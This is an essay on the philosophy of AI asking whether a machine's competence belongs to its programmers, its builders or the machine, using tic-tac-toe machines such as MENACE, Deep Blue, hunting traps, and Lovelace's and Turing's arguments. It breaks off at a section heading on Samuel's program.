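# Whether the Intelligence of a Designed System Belongs to Its Programmers, Its Engineers or the System Itself

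## The question, the candidates and three machines that play the same game

When a designed system does something that would take intelligence in a person, such as winning at chess, philosophers of artificial intelligence ask whose intelligence was at work. Some credit the programmers, who wrote the instructions the system follows. Others credit the engineers, who built the machine or set up the training that produced its behaviour. Still others credit the system itself.

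People usually ask this question about impressive machines such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in the United States) is an easier place to begin, because one can lay out everything inside a machine that plays it. Two players take turns to mark a three-by-three grid, and the first to complete a row, column or diagonal wins. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 255,168 ways a game can run and 5,478 possible positions, including the empty board and finished games. If rotations and mirror images count as one position, 765 remain. A poster by the design office Dubberly gives the same totals for positions. The game always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so the most a player can guarantee is never to lose. Machines have reached that standard, or come close to it, in very different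 ways.

### A table of moves

The simplest method is to write down a good move for every situation the player can meet. Such a list, which pairs each possible input with a stored output, is called a lookup table. Randall Munroe drew one for his web comic xkcd, titled *Complete map of optimal Tic-Tac-Toe moves*. It has one large square map for each side, and the biggest red symbol on the map marks the opening move. When the opponent replies, the reader zooms in on the part of the map for that reply, plays the biggest red symbol there, and repeats this until the game ends. Munroe told the magazine Math Horizons that making the map left him with a callus on his hand. The map seems to have had errors at first, since a blog post, *XKCD, tic-tac-toe, and fractal goodness*, describes readers "debugging" it.

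In this case a person, Munroe, wrote every answer, but the map doesn't include his reasons. A reader who follows the red symbols doesn't need whatever Munroe understood about threats and blocks.

A machine can also run entirely on a table of answers that no person worked out. To find the shortest possible table for unbeatable play, Lomont expressed the requirements as logical conditions and ran a general-purpose solver on them, which produced 22 rows for a player who moves first and 74 for one who moves second. Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman did something similar in 1978 with a machine made of about 10,000 wooden parts from a construction toy. According to a letter from Hillis, quoted in the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for the *Original Tinkertoy Computer*, a program on a separate computer generated the tree of possible games and worked out how to connect the machine's 140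 logic gates. Dewdney's *A Tinkertoy computer that plays tic-tac-toe* describes a later version, in which a reading head travels down 48 rows of "memory spindles" until one row matches the board, and a wooden duck then swings down to point at the number of the move.

### A search

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Rapaport's *Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy* (2002) reproduces a short program for tic-tac-toe: complete a line if you can; otherwise block the opponent's line; otherwise make or prevent a double threat; otherwise take a corner; otherwise take any free square. Someone who understood the game put that understanding into the instructions.

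A search program doesn't need such advice. Lomont's program first scores each finished game +1 if the first player has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if the second player has won. It then works backwards to the empty board, scoring every position. Suppose the first player is to move and the three available moves lead to positions scored 0, −1 and +1. The current position gets +1, because the first player can choose the best of the three. If the second player were to move, it would get −1. The program plays by picking a move with the best score for its side. Over 100,000 games as first player against an opponent who moved at random, it won 96,844 and drew 3,156. As second player it won 77,579 and drew 22,421. It never lost, and it drew every game against itself.

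Lomont wrote the rules of the game, the three scores and the rule for working backwards. Nobody wrote down which move to make in any position. His program does the calculation once and keeps the results, but another program might repeat it before each turn and play equally well.

Chess has far too many positions for this. A chess program looks a limited way ahead, then uses a formula called the evaluation function to estimate the value of each unfinished position it has reached. The formula might add up the pieces on each side and the safety of each king, and somebody has to decide how much each feature should count. Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), left part of that work to the computer. He gave his draughts program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features he thought relevant, but did not specify their relative importance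 or even whether each was good or bad. After eight or ten hours of play, the program had learned to play better than he could.

### MENACE

At the start of the 1960s, Donald Michie wanted to study learning of this sort but had no computer, so he used matchboxes. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes his device, MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. It always moves first, and it has one box for each essentially different position in which it must choose a move. Michie counted 287 of these positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, gets 304, as does every later builder whose count he could find. That total consists of 1 box for MENACE's opening move, 12 for its second, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. Its fifth move needs no box, since only one square is left.

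Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. At the start, the opening box holds four beads for every available move, and boxes for the second, third and fourth moves hold three, two and one. To get a move, an operator finds the box with the current position drawn on it, shakes it and tilts it forward. The colour of the first bead to reach the front determines the move. If the machine loses, the operator removes the bead that came out of each box used in the game. If it draws, he puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it wins, with three more.

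The board's symmetry leaves only three different openings (corner, edge and centre), so MENACE's opening box starts with twelve beads, four for each, and each opening has a one in three chance. If MENACE opens in a corner and wins, the box holds seven corner beads out of fifteen, and the chance of a corner opening rises to 47 per cent. If it loses, the box holds three out of eleven, and the chance falls to 27 per cent. A box for the fourth move has only one bead of each colour, so a single loss permanently removes the move that was played.

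This is training, the automatic adjustment of a system's internal numbers so that it scores better on a stated measure. MENACE has 1,087 such numbers by Brooks's count, each the number of beads of one colour in one box, and it starts with 1,720 beads. In a neural network, the kind of system behind current chatbots, the corresponding numbers are the weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the network does.

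MENACE can be counted among the machines that never lose only with a qualification, because when Michie simulated its learning on a computer, neither of his two runs against a random opponent reached infallible play. He blamed reinforcements that were too strong, which made the machine settle early on bad habits. Brooks also ran simulations, each with 4,000 training games against one of three opponents, then froze the beads and tested the trained machine against all three. The figures are percentages of wins, draws and losses.

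| Training opponent | Tested against random play | Tested against perfect play | Tested against perfect play with 25% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| Perfect with 25% random moves | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

After training against a perfect player, MENACE never lost to that player but lost one game in seven to an opponent who moved at random. A perfect player keeps the game to a few sequences of moves, so a random opponent can reach positions whose boxes hold almost the same beads as they did before training.

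Michie decided which positions should share a box, how many beads each box should start with and how many to add after a win. He did not write the bead counts that a trained MENACE ends up with, which make it play better than chance. Munroe's map and Lomont's search have designed-in competence, because a person worked out the map's answers and the search's steps. MENACE's competence is learned, since it arose through feedback without anyone writing the steps of good play.

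### Two more candidates

Michie was an engineer in the sense used here, since he built the device and set up its training. He was also a programmer of sorts, because the operator follows his written rules. But training also involves people who are not on the usual list of programmers, engineers and system.

One group is the people who produced the training data. For MENACE the data are games, and half the moves in them are the opponent's. In Brooks's figures, with the same boxes and the same reward rule, the choice of opponent made the difference between MENACE losing 72 per cent of games to a perfect player and losing none. In *Writing a tic-tac-toe program*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2006, the computer scientist Donald Knuth describes two programs he wrote as a student. One, the expert, played by a strategy he had planned in advance. The other, the learner, began with no strategy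 and kept a single digit for each position, which went up after a win and down after a loss. After about 120 games against the expert, the learner no longer lost. Some of what it gained presumably came from Knuth's own strategy, through the expert's moves. But two learners playing each other also came to draw, after about 350 games, without any expert play to learn from. At the other extreme, the text used to train a neural network has a vast number of human authors, most of whom never heard of the project.

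The other addition is the user. Brooks divides the human work around MENACE between two imaginary people. "Alan" operates the boxes by following instructions so complete that he needs no judgement and need not know he is part of a game. "Donald" plays against the machine, but he also starts each game, keeps the board, recognises three in a row and announces the result. The boxes contain no information about lines or winning. Brooks concludes that the combination of Alan's rule-following and the beads is what learns. Anyone who credits "the system" with intelligence therefore has to say where it ends and whether it includes a person who does part of its work.

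### Competence, intelligence and agency

People disagree partly because they use the word "intelligence" to mean several things. Competence is the least demanding of these, a reliable ability to succeed at a task over a range of circumstances, with or without understanding. A machine that follows Lomont's 22 rows has it.

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but people ordinarily expect it to involve more than success at one task. They expect it to carry over to unfamiliar problems, and many expect some grasp of what is going on. Brooks compares MENACE with a child who has learned just two rules: complete a line if possible, and otherwise block one. A player that follows those rules and otherwise moves at random loses 4 per cent of games to a random opponent. MENACE still lost 6 per cent after practising against a random opponent for 4,000 games. The child can also apply the idea of a row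 to any line on the board, whereas what MENACE learns in one matchbox never carries over to another. Much stronger systems can be narrow too. Brooks once asked staff at DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the world's best human players at Go, what would have happened if the board had suddenly grown from 19 by 19 to 29 by 29. They laughed and said the program would have failed completely even on an 18 by 18 board.

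Agency means acting for an end, in such a way that the action would change if it no longer served that end. The University of Göttingen's *MENACE* page calls the matchbox machine an "agent", but in the study of learning by reward that is a technical term for whatever takes the actions and receives the rewards. To test for agency in the stricter sense, suppose the players agree that three in a row now loses. Munroe's map still gives the same moves, which are now bad. In Lomont's program, someone must swap the scores for winning and losing, and the calculation then gives new moves throughout. MENACE's boxes need no redesign. The judge rewards and punishes by the new rule, and the moves shift over many games. Whether either kind of adjustment amounts to acting for an end is open to dispute, particularly as a person supplies the end in both.

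### Origin, possession and credit

"Whose intelligence is it?" also combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is what produced a competence (origin), the second is what has and exercises it now (possession), and the third is who deserves praise or blame for it or for its use (credit).

The skill in Munroe's map fairly clearly came from Munroe, with some help from his readers. It is harder to say who or what has that skill. The map makes no moves, and a guest who follows it will not lose but may be helpless without it, so perhaps only the guest and the map together have the skill. If the guest hides the map under the table to win a bet, only the guest is to blame, although every good move came from Munroe.

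The search program shows another way the questions can have different answers. Its play originates in Lomont's instructions, but he need never have considered the position on the board, and the program would keep drawing games even if he forgot how to play. He deserves praise for writing code that works, though it is less obvious that he deserves it for a particular move.

The origin of MENACE's skill is divided among Michie's design, the opponents' games and the luck of which beads came out. Possession stays with the trained boxes rather than with any of these sources. The boxes would play just as well in another town, with an operator who had never heard of Michie, while Michie himself would get only random moves from a fresh set. Hardly anyone would give credit to the operator, who only matches pictures and colours. If the machine plays badly because it trained against a random player,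 the fault lies with whoever chose that opponent.

Hillis claims in his letter that his wooden machine never loses, but a few lines later he admits that it is "flaky" and that its fishing line needs constant tightening. When the line slips and the machine makes a bad move, the game tree from the other computer is still correct, so the blame should go to the people who assembled the machine.

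## Alarm clocks and traps: devices that carry out a plan made earlier

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in a match in New York in May 1997. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in Philadelphia the year before. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the format as "machine and humans, versus a human", since a team of IBM programmers and chess experts reprogrammed the computer between games. A team member also sat at the board, typed in Kasparov's moves and moved the machine's pieces, much as "Alan" does for MENACE. So it is unclear exactly what beat Kasparov, even before considering intelligence, and it helps to know what each person contributed.

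### How the IBM team divided the work

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane did most of the design. Hsu worked mainly on the chess chip, a processor that only plays chess. The chip in the team's earlier machines could only generate the possible moves in a position. It had about 36,000 transistors and took six months to design. The new one took more than three years and had over a million transistors, because it could also evaluate positions and run a short search by itself. A revised version played in 1997. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, the machine had 480 of these chips, which provided most of its computing power. They were installed in an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, 16 chips to each, and together they examined about 200 million positions a second.

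Speed alone would not have been enough. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997, *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*) estimates that a player usually has about 35 moves to choose from. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means considering 35 × 35 = 1,225 sequences. Looking six moves ahead means considering 1.8 billion, which Deep Blue could get through in about nine seconds. Twelve moves ahead gives 3.4 billion billion, which would take it more than 500 years.

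The search software, which Hoane looked after, has to avoid most of this work, and chess programs do so with a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It then examines another move and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop that move without looking at the other 34 replies, because the opponent needs only one good answer. If the program always examined the best moves first, a search twelve moves deep would need only about 3.7 billion final positions, or 18 seconds of Deep Blue's time. It would still pick a move as good as the full search's. No real program orders its moves perfectly, so the actual saving is smaller.

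Deep Blue's designers reported that the evaluation function it applied at the end of each line of play recognised about 8,000 patterns. They wanted to include every consideration in chess books and add others to address the known weaknesses of chess computers. They set most of the values by hand, a job that Samuel had left to his program.

Grandmasters contributed more directly. Joel Benjamin, with help from three others, compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions. When a game reached one of these, Deep Blue played the stored move immediately. In positions outside the book, it used a summary of some 700,000 games to give a bonus to moves that grandmasters had often played. It usually ran a search as well, in case players had overlooked a stronger move, but if the bonus was large enough it could move without searching.

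The machine's competence therefore came from engineers, programmers, chess advisers and thousands of players who had no part in the project. Kasparov may have been one of those players, in which case some of the skill that beat him came from his own play. Van Gelder notes that almost every match Kasparov had played in the previous twenty years was on record, and describes Deep Blue as "intimately familiar" with his game.

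### Kasparov's comparison

Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, calls Deep Blue's win over him "a human achievement by the members of the IBM team". He says the machine was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". He also quotes Igor Aleksander, a British pioneer of neural networks, who thought people had recognised the result as a triumph for programmers but not as a rival to the intelligence that helps them lead their lives.

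Kasparov claims here that the achievement belonged to the IBM team and that the machine had no intelligence to speak of. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the team's intelligence doesn't rule out intelligence in the machine. In the same essay, Kasparov mentions that he is coaching the nineteen-year-old Magnus Carlsen. If Carlsen won a game with an idea he had learned from Kasparov, Kasparov would deserve some of the credit, and Carlsen would still have the idea and be able to use it without his coach's help.

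Carlsen brought a great deal of talent to his lessons, whereas Deep Blue got all of its competence from other people. This difference is real, but a thing can get a property entirely from someone else and still have it. A bar of iron that somebody has magnetised attracts nails whether or not that person is present. And if the IBM team had built a machine that everyone agreed was intelligent, that would have been an even greater human achievement. The team's work explains where Deep Blue's chess ability came from and gives the team a strong claim to credit, but it doesn't settle whether the machine itself had any intelligence.

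Kasparov gives a better reason for the comparison in an interview with the journalist Elena Holodny, *Kasparov on interplay between machine learning and humans* (Holodny, 2017), where he distinguishes intelligence as a result from intelligence as a process. He says Deep Blue was intelligent by its results, because it played grandmaster-level chess, but as a process it was "as intelligent as your alarm clock", because its speed of 200 million positions per second gives no insight into how human intelligence works. He estimates, very roughly, that his own choice of a move is 1 per cent calculation and 99 per cent understanding, which includes seeing patterns and drawing on experience, and that the figures are reversed for a machine like Deep Blue.

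Kasparov (2017) wrote in Fortune that Deep Blue "didn't understand chess, or even know it was playing chess" but played it very well.

He has been less dismissive at other times. According to HackerNoon's *Machines that play post Deep Blue*, he said at the time of the 1997 rematch that one could hardly call what he faced intelligence, but that he could "smell" that its decisions were intelligent. In *Range against the machine*, he told Robotics and Automation News that artificial intelligence is "a form of intelligence because it makes decisions". Both remarks fit the idea of intelligence as a result better than the idea of intelligence as a process.

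When the journalist Damir Marusic asked Kasparov in 2026 whether he had revised his opinion that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, Kasparov replied that over the previous six months he had felt more and more that events were confirming it. This reply appears in the Greek text of the interview, Skai's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. He still explains the machines' success mainly by computing power. "Brute computing force is ruling the world of AI", he says in the English excerpts in Friedel (2026), *Kasparov on machine intelligence*.

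### What the person who sets the alarm knows

An alarm clock stores a time, checks it against the current time and rings when the two match. Whoever sets it for seven o'clock knows what it will do and when. It will ring at seven even if its owner is already in the shower or away for the week.

Part of Deep Blue works much like an alarm clock, except that it is triggered by a position instead of a time. For each position in the opening book, someone had chosen the move in advance, and the machine only had to recognise the position. In the last game of the match, Deep Blue played a knight sacrifice from the book on its eighth move, and Kasparov resigned eleven moves later. The people who put the sacrifice there couldn't be sure that Kasparov would allow the position, but they knew what the machine would do if he did.

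After the opening, Deep Blue no longer resembles an alarm clock. A person who sets an alarm already knows when it should ring, but the team did not know which moves Deep Blue would make, and none of them could have played as well as it did. To build it, they needed a good method of searching for moves. Suppose Kasparov moves a bishop on move 25 when he could have moved a rook. Nobody at IBM has thought about either resulting position. Deep Blue searches the lines that follow from the one in front of it, and a different move by Kasparov may well lead to a different reply.

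Deep Blue's designers did not plan its mistakes either. Kasparov told Holodny that when he went over the 1997 games with modern computers, he found serious errors by both himself and Deep Blue, including some that could have turned a drawn position into a lost one. An alarm clock that rings at the wrong time is either broken or wrongly set, but Deep Blue could play a bad move with every part working as its designers intended.

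This doesn't yet make Deep Blue intelligent. A clock that rings at sunrise wherever its owner is also works out times that nobody stored in it and that its designer could not recite. A pocket calculator multiplies numbers that perhaps no one has ever multiplied before. Whether a machine's ability to surprise its makers is evidence of originality is a separate question. But a machine can "carry out a plan made earlier" either by delivering an answer that someone chose, which is all Kasparov's alarm clock does, or by using a method to reach an answer that nobody had.

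The clock also responds to only one fact, the time, whereas Deep Blue could find a good move in an enormous range of positions. Someone who says that the two are equally unintelligent as processes must ignore this difference or explain why it doesn't count.

### McDermott's reply

Kasparov's supporters can argue that Deep Blue takes a huge number of mindless steps, and that adding more steps does not make a mindless process intelligent. Many commentators said something similar in 1997. The computer scientist Drew McDermott answered them in the New York Times within days of the match. In the longer version of his article, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he accuses them of assuming that only intelligent thinking can produce intelligent behaviour.

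McDermott argues that an explanation of intelligence must eventually come down to parts that do simple things without intelligence. Suppose a theory says that a grandmaster finds good moves because one part of the mind suggests moves and another part recognises the good ones. If the part that recognises good moves must itself be intelligent, the theory still has to explain how that part works. In people, the unintelligent parts presumably include neurons, so if a system built from such parts could not be intelligent, Kasparov could not be intelligent either.

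McDermott tends to agree that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, but he questions the usual evidence for this, which is that they aren't aware of doing so. He thinks awareness is a poor guide to what goes on in a mind. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparing the position on the board with 10,000 others that he has studied. To him, the right comparison "just occurs". If a computer did the same, an observer could watch it check the positions one after another, and the process would look as blind as Deep Blue's search.

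This is a problem for Kasparov's estimate that 99 per cent of his choice is understanding. He notices little calculation, but he cannot tell by introspection what the understanding consists of, and some of it may be a laborious process he is unaware of.

McDermott's argument answers an objection to Deep Blue's intelligence but gives no reason to believe that Deep Blue is intelligent, since an alarm clock, too, consists of unintelligent parts. He also observes that a log of Deep Blue's computations makes perfect sense to chess masters. This does distinguish Deep Blue from an alarm clock, because studying the inside of a clock would teach nobody anything about getting up. IBM refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match, and McDermott compares handing them over to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants.

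He nevertheless begins by agreeing that Deep Blue is "not actually intelligent", because its abilities are so narrow. It can't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it has just won. By the end he is willing to call it "a little bit" intelligent. The two verdicts make reasonable sense together if intelligence comes in degrees rather than being all or nothing, and Deep Blue has too little to be called intelligent in ordinary conversation.

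Van Gelder is more generous, crediting Deep Blue with a good deal of the intelligence needed in closed, well-defined domains such as chess, but with no common sense. He argues that no machine could play good chess by searching every line, so Deep Blue must use chess knowledge to concentrate on promising ones. This overstates the role of knowledge in the search. Alpha-beta search discards most lines because they cannot affect the choice, and it would do so in any game of this type. Chess knowledge helps the search by getting good moves examined early, and it matters most when the machine evaluates the positions at the end.

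Kasparov and van Gelder draw opposite conclusions from much the same fact. Kasparov sees the human work inside Deep Blue as a reason to praise IBM's staff and not the machine, while van Gelder thinks the human knowledge inside it is what makes its choices intelligent. Their disagreement is some evidence that the origin of the knowledge doesn't decide whose intelligence it is.

The disagreement is over whether "intelligent" describes a result or a way of achieving it. McDermott compares people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess with people who deny that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Anything that stays up and travels through the air under its own power is flying, and flapping is only one way to do it. If thinking is like flying, Kasparov has already conceded the point by allowing that Deep Blue was intelligent in its results. If thinking is more like flapping,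 one would need to know which features of the human process are essential, and his estimate of 1 per cent and 99 per cent doesn't identify them.

### The hunter in the trap

An alarm clock usually goes off near the person who set it, at a time that person chose, whereas a trap goes off when an animal comes along, and the hunter may be miles away. A trap is a useful comparison for Deep Blue because the trap's maker plans a response without knowing when or whether it will be needed.

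In 1988 Susan Vogel exhibited a tightly rolled hunting net, made by the Zande people of Central Africa, in a New York gallery. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the catalogue that the net was not a work of art. In *Vogel's Net*, the anthropologist Alfred Gell (1996) replies that animal traps could well be exhibited as art. He says they embody complex ideas about the relationship between people and animals, and that they model the hunter and his idea of the prey's world.

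He means "model" literally. In a trap that shoots an arrow at a passing animal, a cord stretched across the path serves as the sensor. When the animal pushes against the cord, the cord pulls the trigger, a two-position switch that releases the bow. The bow then drives the arrow into the animal with the energy the hunter stored when he bent it. A hunter waiting in the bushes would similarly notice the animal, decide to shoot and let go of the string. Gell regards the trap as a working substitute for the hunter, a kind of robot.

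A trap also has to suit its victim. One of Gell's examples is a trap for chimpanzees that exploits their caution. A less careful animal might rush through an obstacle and escape, but a chimpanzee stops to investigate and so sets off the trap. The hunter doesn't need to be faster or stronger than a chimpanzee if he knows how a wary animal reacts to something odd and designs the trap around that reaction.

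Gell attributes the cleverness to the hunter, who knows how the animal usually responds and how to turn that response against it, and denies that such a trap is itself clever or deceitful. But Gell holds that once the trap exists, it really does contain the hunter's knowledge and skill, because otherwise it wouldn't work. They can remain there after the hunter dies, and someone who found the trap could even learn something from it about the animal it was built to catch.

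So Gell attributes the cleverness to the hunter and the knowledge to the trap, and the case of the dead hunter shows why one might want to say both. If an arrow trap kills an antelope the week after its maker's funeral, the trap's success originates with him. But he no longer has the competence, since a dead man has no abilities. His family doesn't have it either, if they have never hunted and don't know where the trap is. The trap is the only thing left that can shoot an antelope on that path.

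The trap's ability is small, and "knowledge" may be too grand a word for it. Suppose the hunter knew that antelopes came down to the stream by a certain path, and tied his cord at the height of an antelope's chest. The position of the cord contains information about antelopes, much as a map contains information about roads. But if the antelopes changed their route, the trap would stay where it was until the hunter moved it. After one shot, it also needs someone to redraw its bow, though that person needn't know anything about antelopes. The hunter gave the trap the ability to do one task in one place, but not his knowledge of what to do when the task changed.

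### Primary and secondary agents

Gell's posthumous *Art and Agency* (1998) distinguishes primary agents, who have intentions of their own, from secondary agents, the artefacts through which primary agents carry out their intentions. Dolls, cars and works of art can be secondary agents.

Gell's most disturbing example is a soldier who lays landmines for the army of the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot. The mines let the soldier do harm at places and times at which he is absent, so Gell doesn't regard them as mere tools left behind, even though they have no desire to kill anyone. In the foreword to the book, the anthropologist Nicholas Thomas describes the soldier as distributing elements of his own efficacy in the form of mines.

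"Agent" has a looser meaning here than in the discussion of noughts and crosses, where agency required that an action would change if it no longer served its end. A landmine doesn't meet that requirement, because it explodes just as readily after the peace treaty, when the soldier may only want to farm the field. A trap doesn't meet it either. If antelopes behaved differently, a hunter would build a different trap, but the one he has already built would not change.

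Gell's distinction fits Deep Blue's purpose quite well, since the IBM team wanted to beat Kasparov and the machine carried out that intention. It fits Deep Blue's skill less well. The hunter knew his prey's habits before he built the trap, and could perhaps have shot the antelope himself, but the IBM team could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Calling Deep Blue their secondary agent identifies whose wishes it served, but doesn't imply that the team ever had the skill to fulfil those wishes.

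### The wrong animal

Suppose that the arrow trap, set for an antelope, kills a neighbour's dog. The mechanism worked as designed. The dog pushed the cord, the trigger moved and the bow released the arrow. Had the hunter been there, he would have seen the dog and not shot. His ability to tell dogs from antelopes was not built into the trap, which responds only to pressure at a certain height. He relied on the fact that, on that path, the pressure usually came from an antelope.

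If the trap had killed a wild pig instead, the hunter might have been delighted. The trap would have done the same thing, and only his wishes, or his neighbour's, make one catch an accident and the other good luck. The trap is therefore a limited model of the hunter, because it copies his response to the expected animal but nothing he would have used to recognise an exception.

Chess machines have a milder form of the same weakness. Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985. He won every game, but in one he got into trouble and escaped by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused. Presumably the machine's evaluation gave too much weight to the captured piece. Extra pieces usually help a player to win, just as pressure on the cord usually comes from an antelope, but Kasparov found a position in which they didn't help. He trapped the machine much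 as Gell's hunter traps a chimpanzee, by making its normal response the wrong one.

According to van Gelder, by 1997 computers were also setting traps of this sort, making moves that coaxed an opponent into a position that looked strong but turned out, many moves later, to be bad. A human player who does this normally has some idea of what the opponent will find tempting, but a search program doesn't need one. It can choose a move because the long lines that follow from it score well, and an opponent who hasn't seen that far ahead plays into one of them. This looks like a trap to the opponent, although neither the program nor its programmers planned to deceive anyone.

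### A trap that nobody planned

A spider's web is a trap that nobody planned. Young orb-weaving spiders build webs without having seen one. The spider lays threads outwards from a centre, like the spokes of a wheel, and then adds a sticky spiral across them. When an insect sticks to the spiral, its struggles shake the spokes, and the spider, waiting at the centre, can feel which way to run. The parts match those of the arrow trap fairly well, with the threads as the sensor and the spider as the part that kills. Someone who found an empty web could make a decent guess at the size of insect it was good for catching.

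Spider webs are awkward for Gell's argument. He said that a trap contains the hunter's knowledge because it would not work without that knowledge. A web also works, so by the same reasoning it would contain knowledge about insects, but it is hard to say whose knowledge that would be. The spider may adapt its web to the space available, which takes considerable skill but hardly shows that it understands why webs catch flies. Naming evolution as the designer doesn't settle the question either, because natural selection has no foresight or knowledge of flies.

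It seems safer to say only that the shape of the web fits the size and habits of the insects it catches. The arrow trap's shape and position likewise fit the habits of antelopes, in this case because a person knew those habits and used the knowledge. That history matters a great deal to where the trap's competence came from and whom to praise for it, but it makes no difference to what the trap can do. If a hunter could weave an exact copy of a spider's web, knowing the purpose of every thread, his copy would catch the same flies.

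A web can also catch the wrong thing. Spiders sometimes cut out a leaf or a dangerous insect and repair the hole. So some catches can be better than others even when no one decided in advance what the trap was for, although that depends on the spider's needs and not on anything in the threads.

Competence can't always belong to the person who thought it out, since the hunter who devised the trap is dead and nobody devised the web. Deep Blue's makers, by contrast, were alive after its match with Kasparov, who complains that IBM quickly shut down the project and gave him no chance of revenge. They remembered what they had done, yet none of them could play at the level of the computer they had retired. They were still able to build another one, but if Deep Blue's skill had been theirs all along, they would still have had that skill too.

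## The argument that a machine does only what it is told

People who credit the programmer with a machine's cleverness don't usually go into who had which skill. They say that a computer does only what it is told. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

Premise 1: A machine does only what its instructions fix.

Premise 2: Whatever the instructions fix, the programmer put in.

Conclusion: If a machine shows any intelligence, the programmer put it in, so the intelligence is the programmer's.

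The argument does not depend on what the instructions contain, so if it works at all, it works equally well for a pocket calculator, Deep Blue and any computer anyone will ever program.

The trouble is that "put in" can mean either caused or thought of. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to divide 1 by 7 and write down the first thousand decimal places. Her instruction fixes the last digit, which is 8, and in one sense she put it in, since she caused the pupil to write it. But she may have no idea what that digit will be, because she thought only of the division and where to stop.

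If "put in" means "caused", it is nearly true that the programmer put in whatever the instructions fix. (Users, opponents and data also affect what a program does, and the instructions fix only how it responds to them.) But then the conclusion is merely that the programmer caused the machine to behave intelligently, which nobody disputes. If "put in" means "thought of", the conclusion is more interesting, because whoever thought of a clever move has a good claim to the cleverness in it. But most programmers haven't thought of everything their instructions fix. Lomont's instructions fix a move for every position in noughts and crosses, and he didn't think of the moves. The argument persuades people because they take "put in" to mean "caused" when they accept the premise and "thought of" when they read the conclusion.

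An essay in The American Scholar makes an attractive case for the programmer's side, arguing that a computer can't think and that its value lies in letting people think and then preserving their thoughts "in executable form". This describes a chess program's opening book well, but a search program preserves somebody's thoughts about how to search, which don't include the moves it finds.

### Lovelace's note of 1843

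Writers usually trace the argument to the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never finished. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer, described it in a French article of 1842. The following year Lovelace published an English translation with her own notes, which were much longer than the article. In Note G she says that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

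Lovelace was trying to keep expectations reasonable. She begins Note G by warning that people tend to overrate a new thing and then, in reaction, undervalue it. She also sets out, step by step, how the engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many branches of mathematics. She told Babbage in a letter that she wanted this example because the engine could work the numbers out without a person having done so first. So when she wrote of what "we know how to order", she seems to have meant that we must know the method, but needn't already know the answer.

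But she does say that the engine can't anticipate mathematical truths and that its role is to make available what people already know. That sounds more like the claim that a programmer has thought of everything the machine produces. It is hard to reconcile with her own example of the Bernoulli numbers, unless knowing a formula for them counts as knowing the numbers.

The printed table for the calculation also contains a mistake. One step divides two quantities the wrong way round, so an engine that followed the table exactly would have produced the wrong numbers. Whether the mistake was Lovelace's or the printer's, somebody caused it without intending it. Anyone who has debugged a program knows this difference between what they told the machine to do and what they meant.

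### Turing's surprises

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He considered several versions of her objection, including the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied to that claim by asking who could be certain that their own original work did not just grow from a seed their teachers planted.

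Turing thinks a better objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replies that machines often surprise him, largely because he is careless. For example, he assumes that the voltage at one point in a circuit is the same as at another, forgets that he made the assumption, and is then surprised by the result of the experiment.

This reply would be weak on its own, because it shows only that Turing had not checked his voltages. But he also explains why people find it so hard to believe that a machine could surprise its maker. They assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Turing calls this assumption useful but false, and says it leads people to see no virtue in merely working out consequences.

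The rules of draughts, for example, determine what happens if neither player makes a mistake, and a child can learn them in an afternoon. But nobody knew the result until 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that it is a draw. They had kept dozens of computers working on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Whoever first wrote down the rules "put in" the draw only in the sense that the teacher put in the 8.

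Critics of Turing can reply that surprise only reflects our ignorance. A gambler doesn't know how a die will land, but nobody thinks the die is intelligent. A programmer with more time or a better memory would be surprised less often by the same machine.

The critics are right that a programmer's surprise isn't evidence of intelligence in the machine. But the argument in premises requires her to have thought of whatever was intelligent in the machine's behaviour. If she has no idea which move her chess program will make, she can't have thought of the move, so her surprise weakens her own claim to credit for it.

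The die comes up six about one time in six, however much the gambler needs a six, so it has no success to explain. If a program finds good moves in thousands of positions that its author has never examined, her ignorance doesn't explain why the moves are good. Even if she worked through the program with pencil and paper and found a move before the computer did, the computer would play just as well as before. The move would no longer surprise her, but she would have found it by carrying out the program herself.

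### How Samuel's program learned

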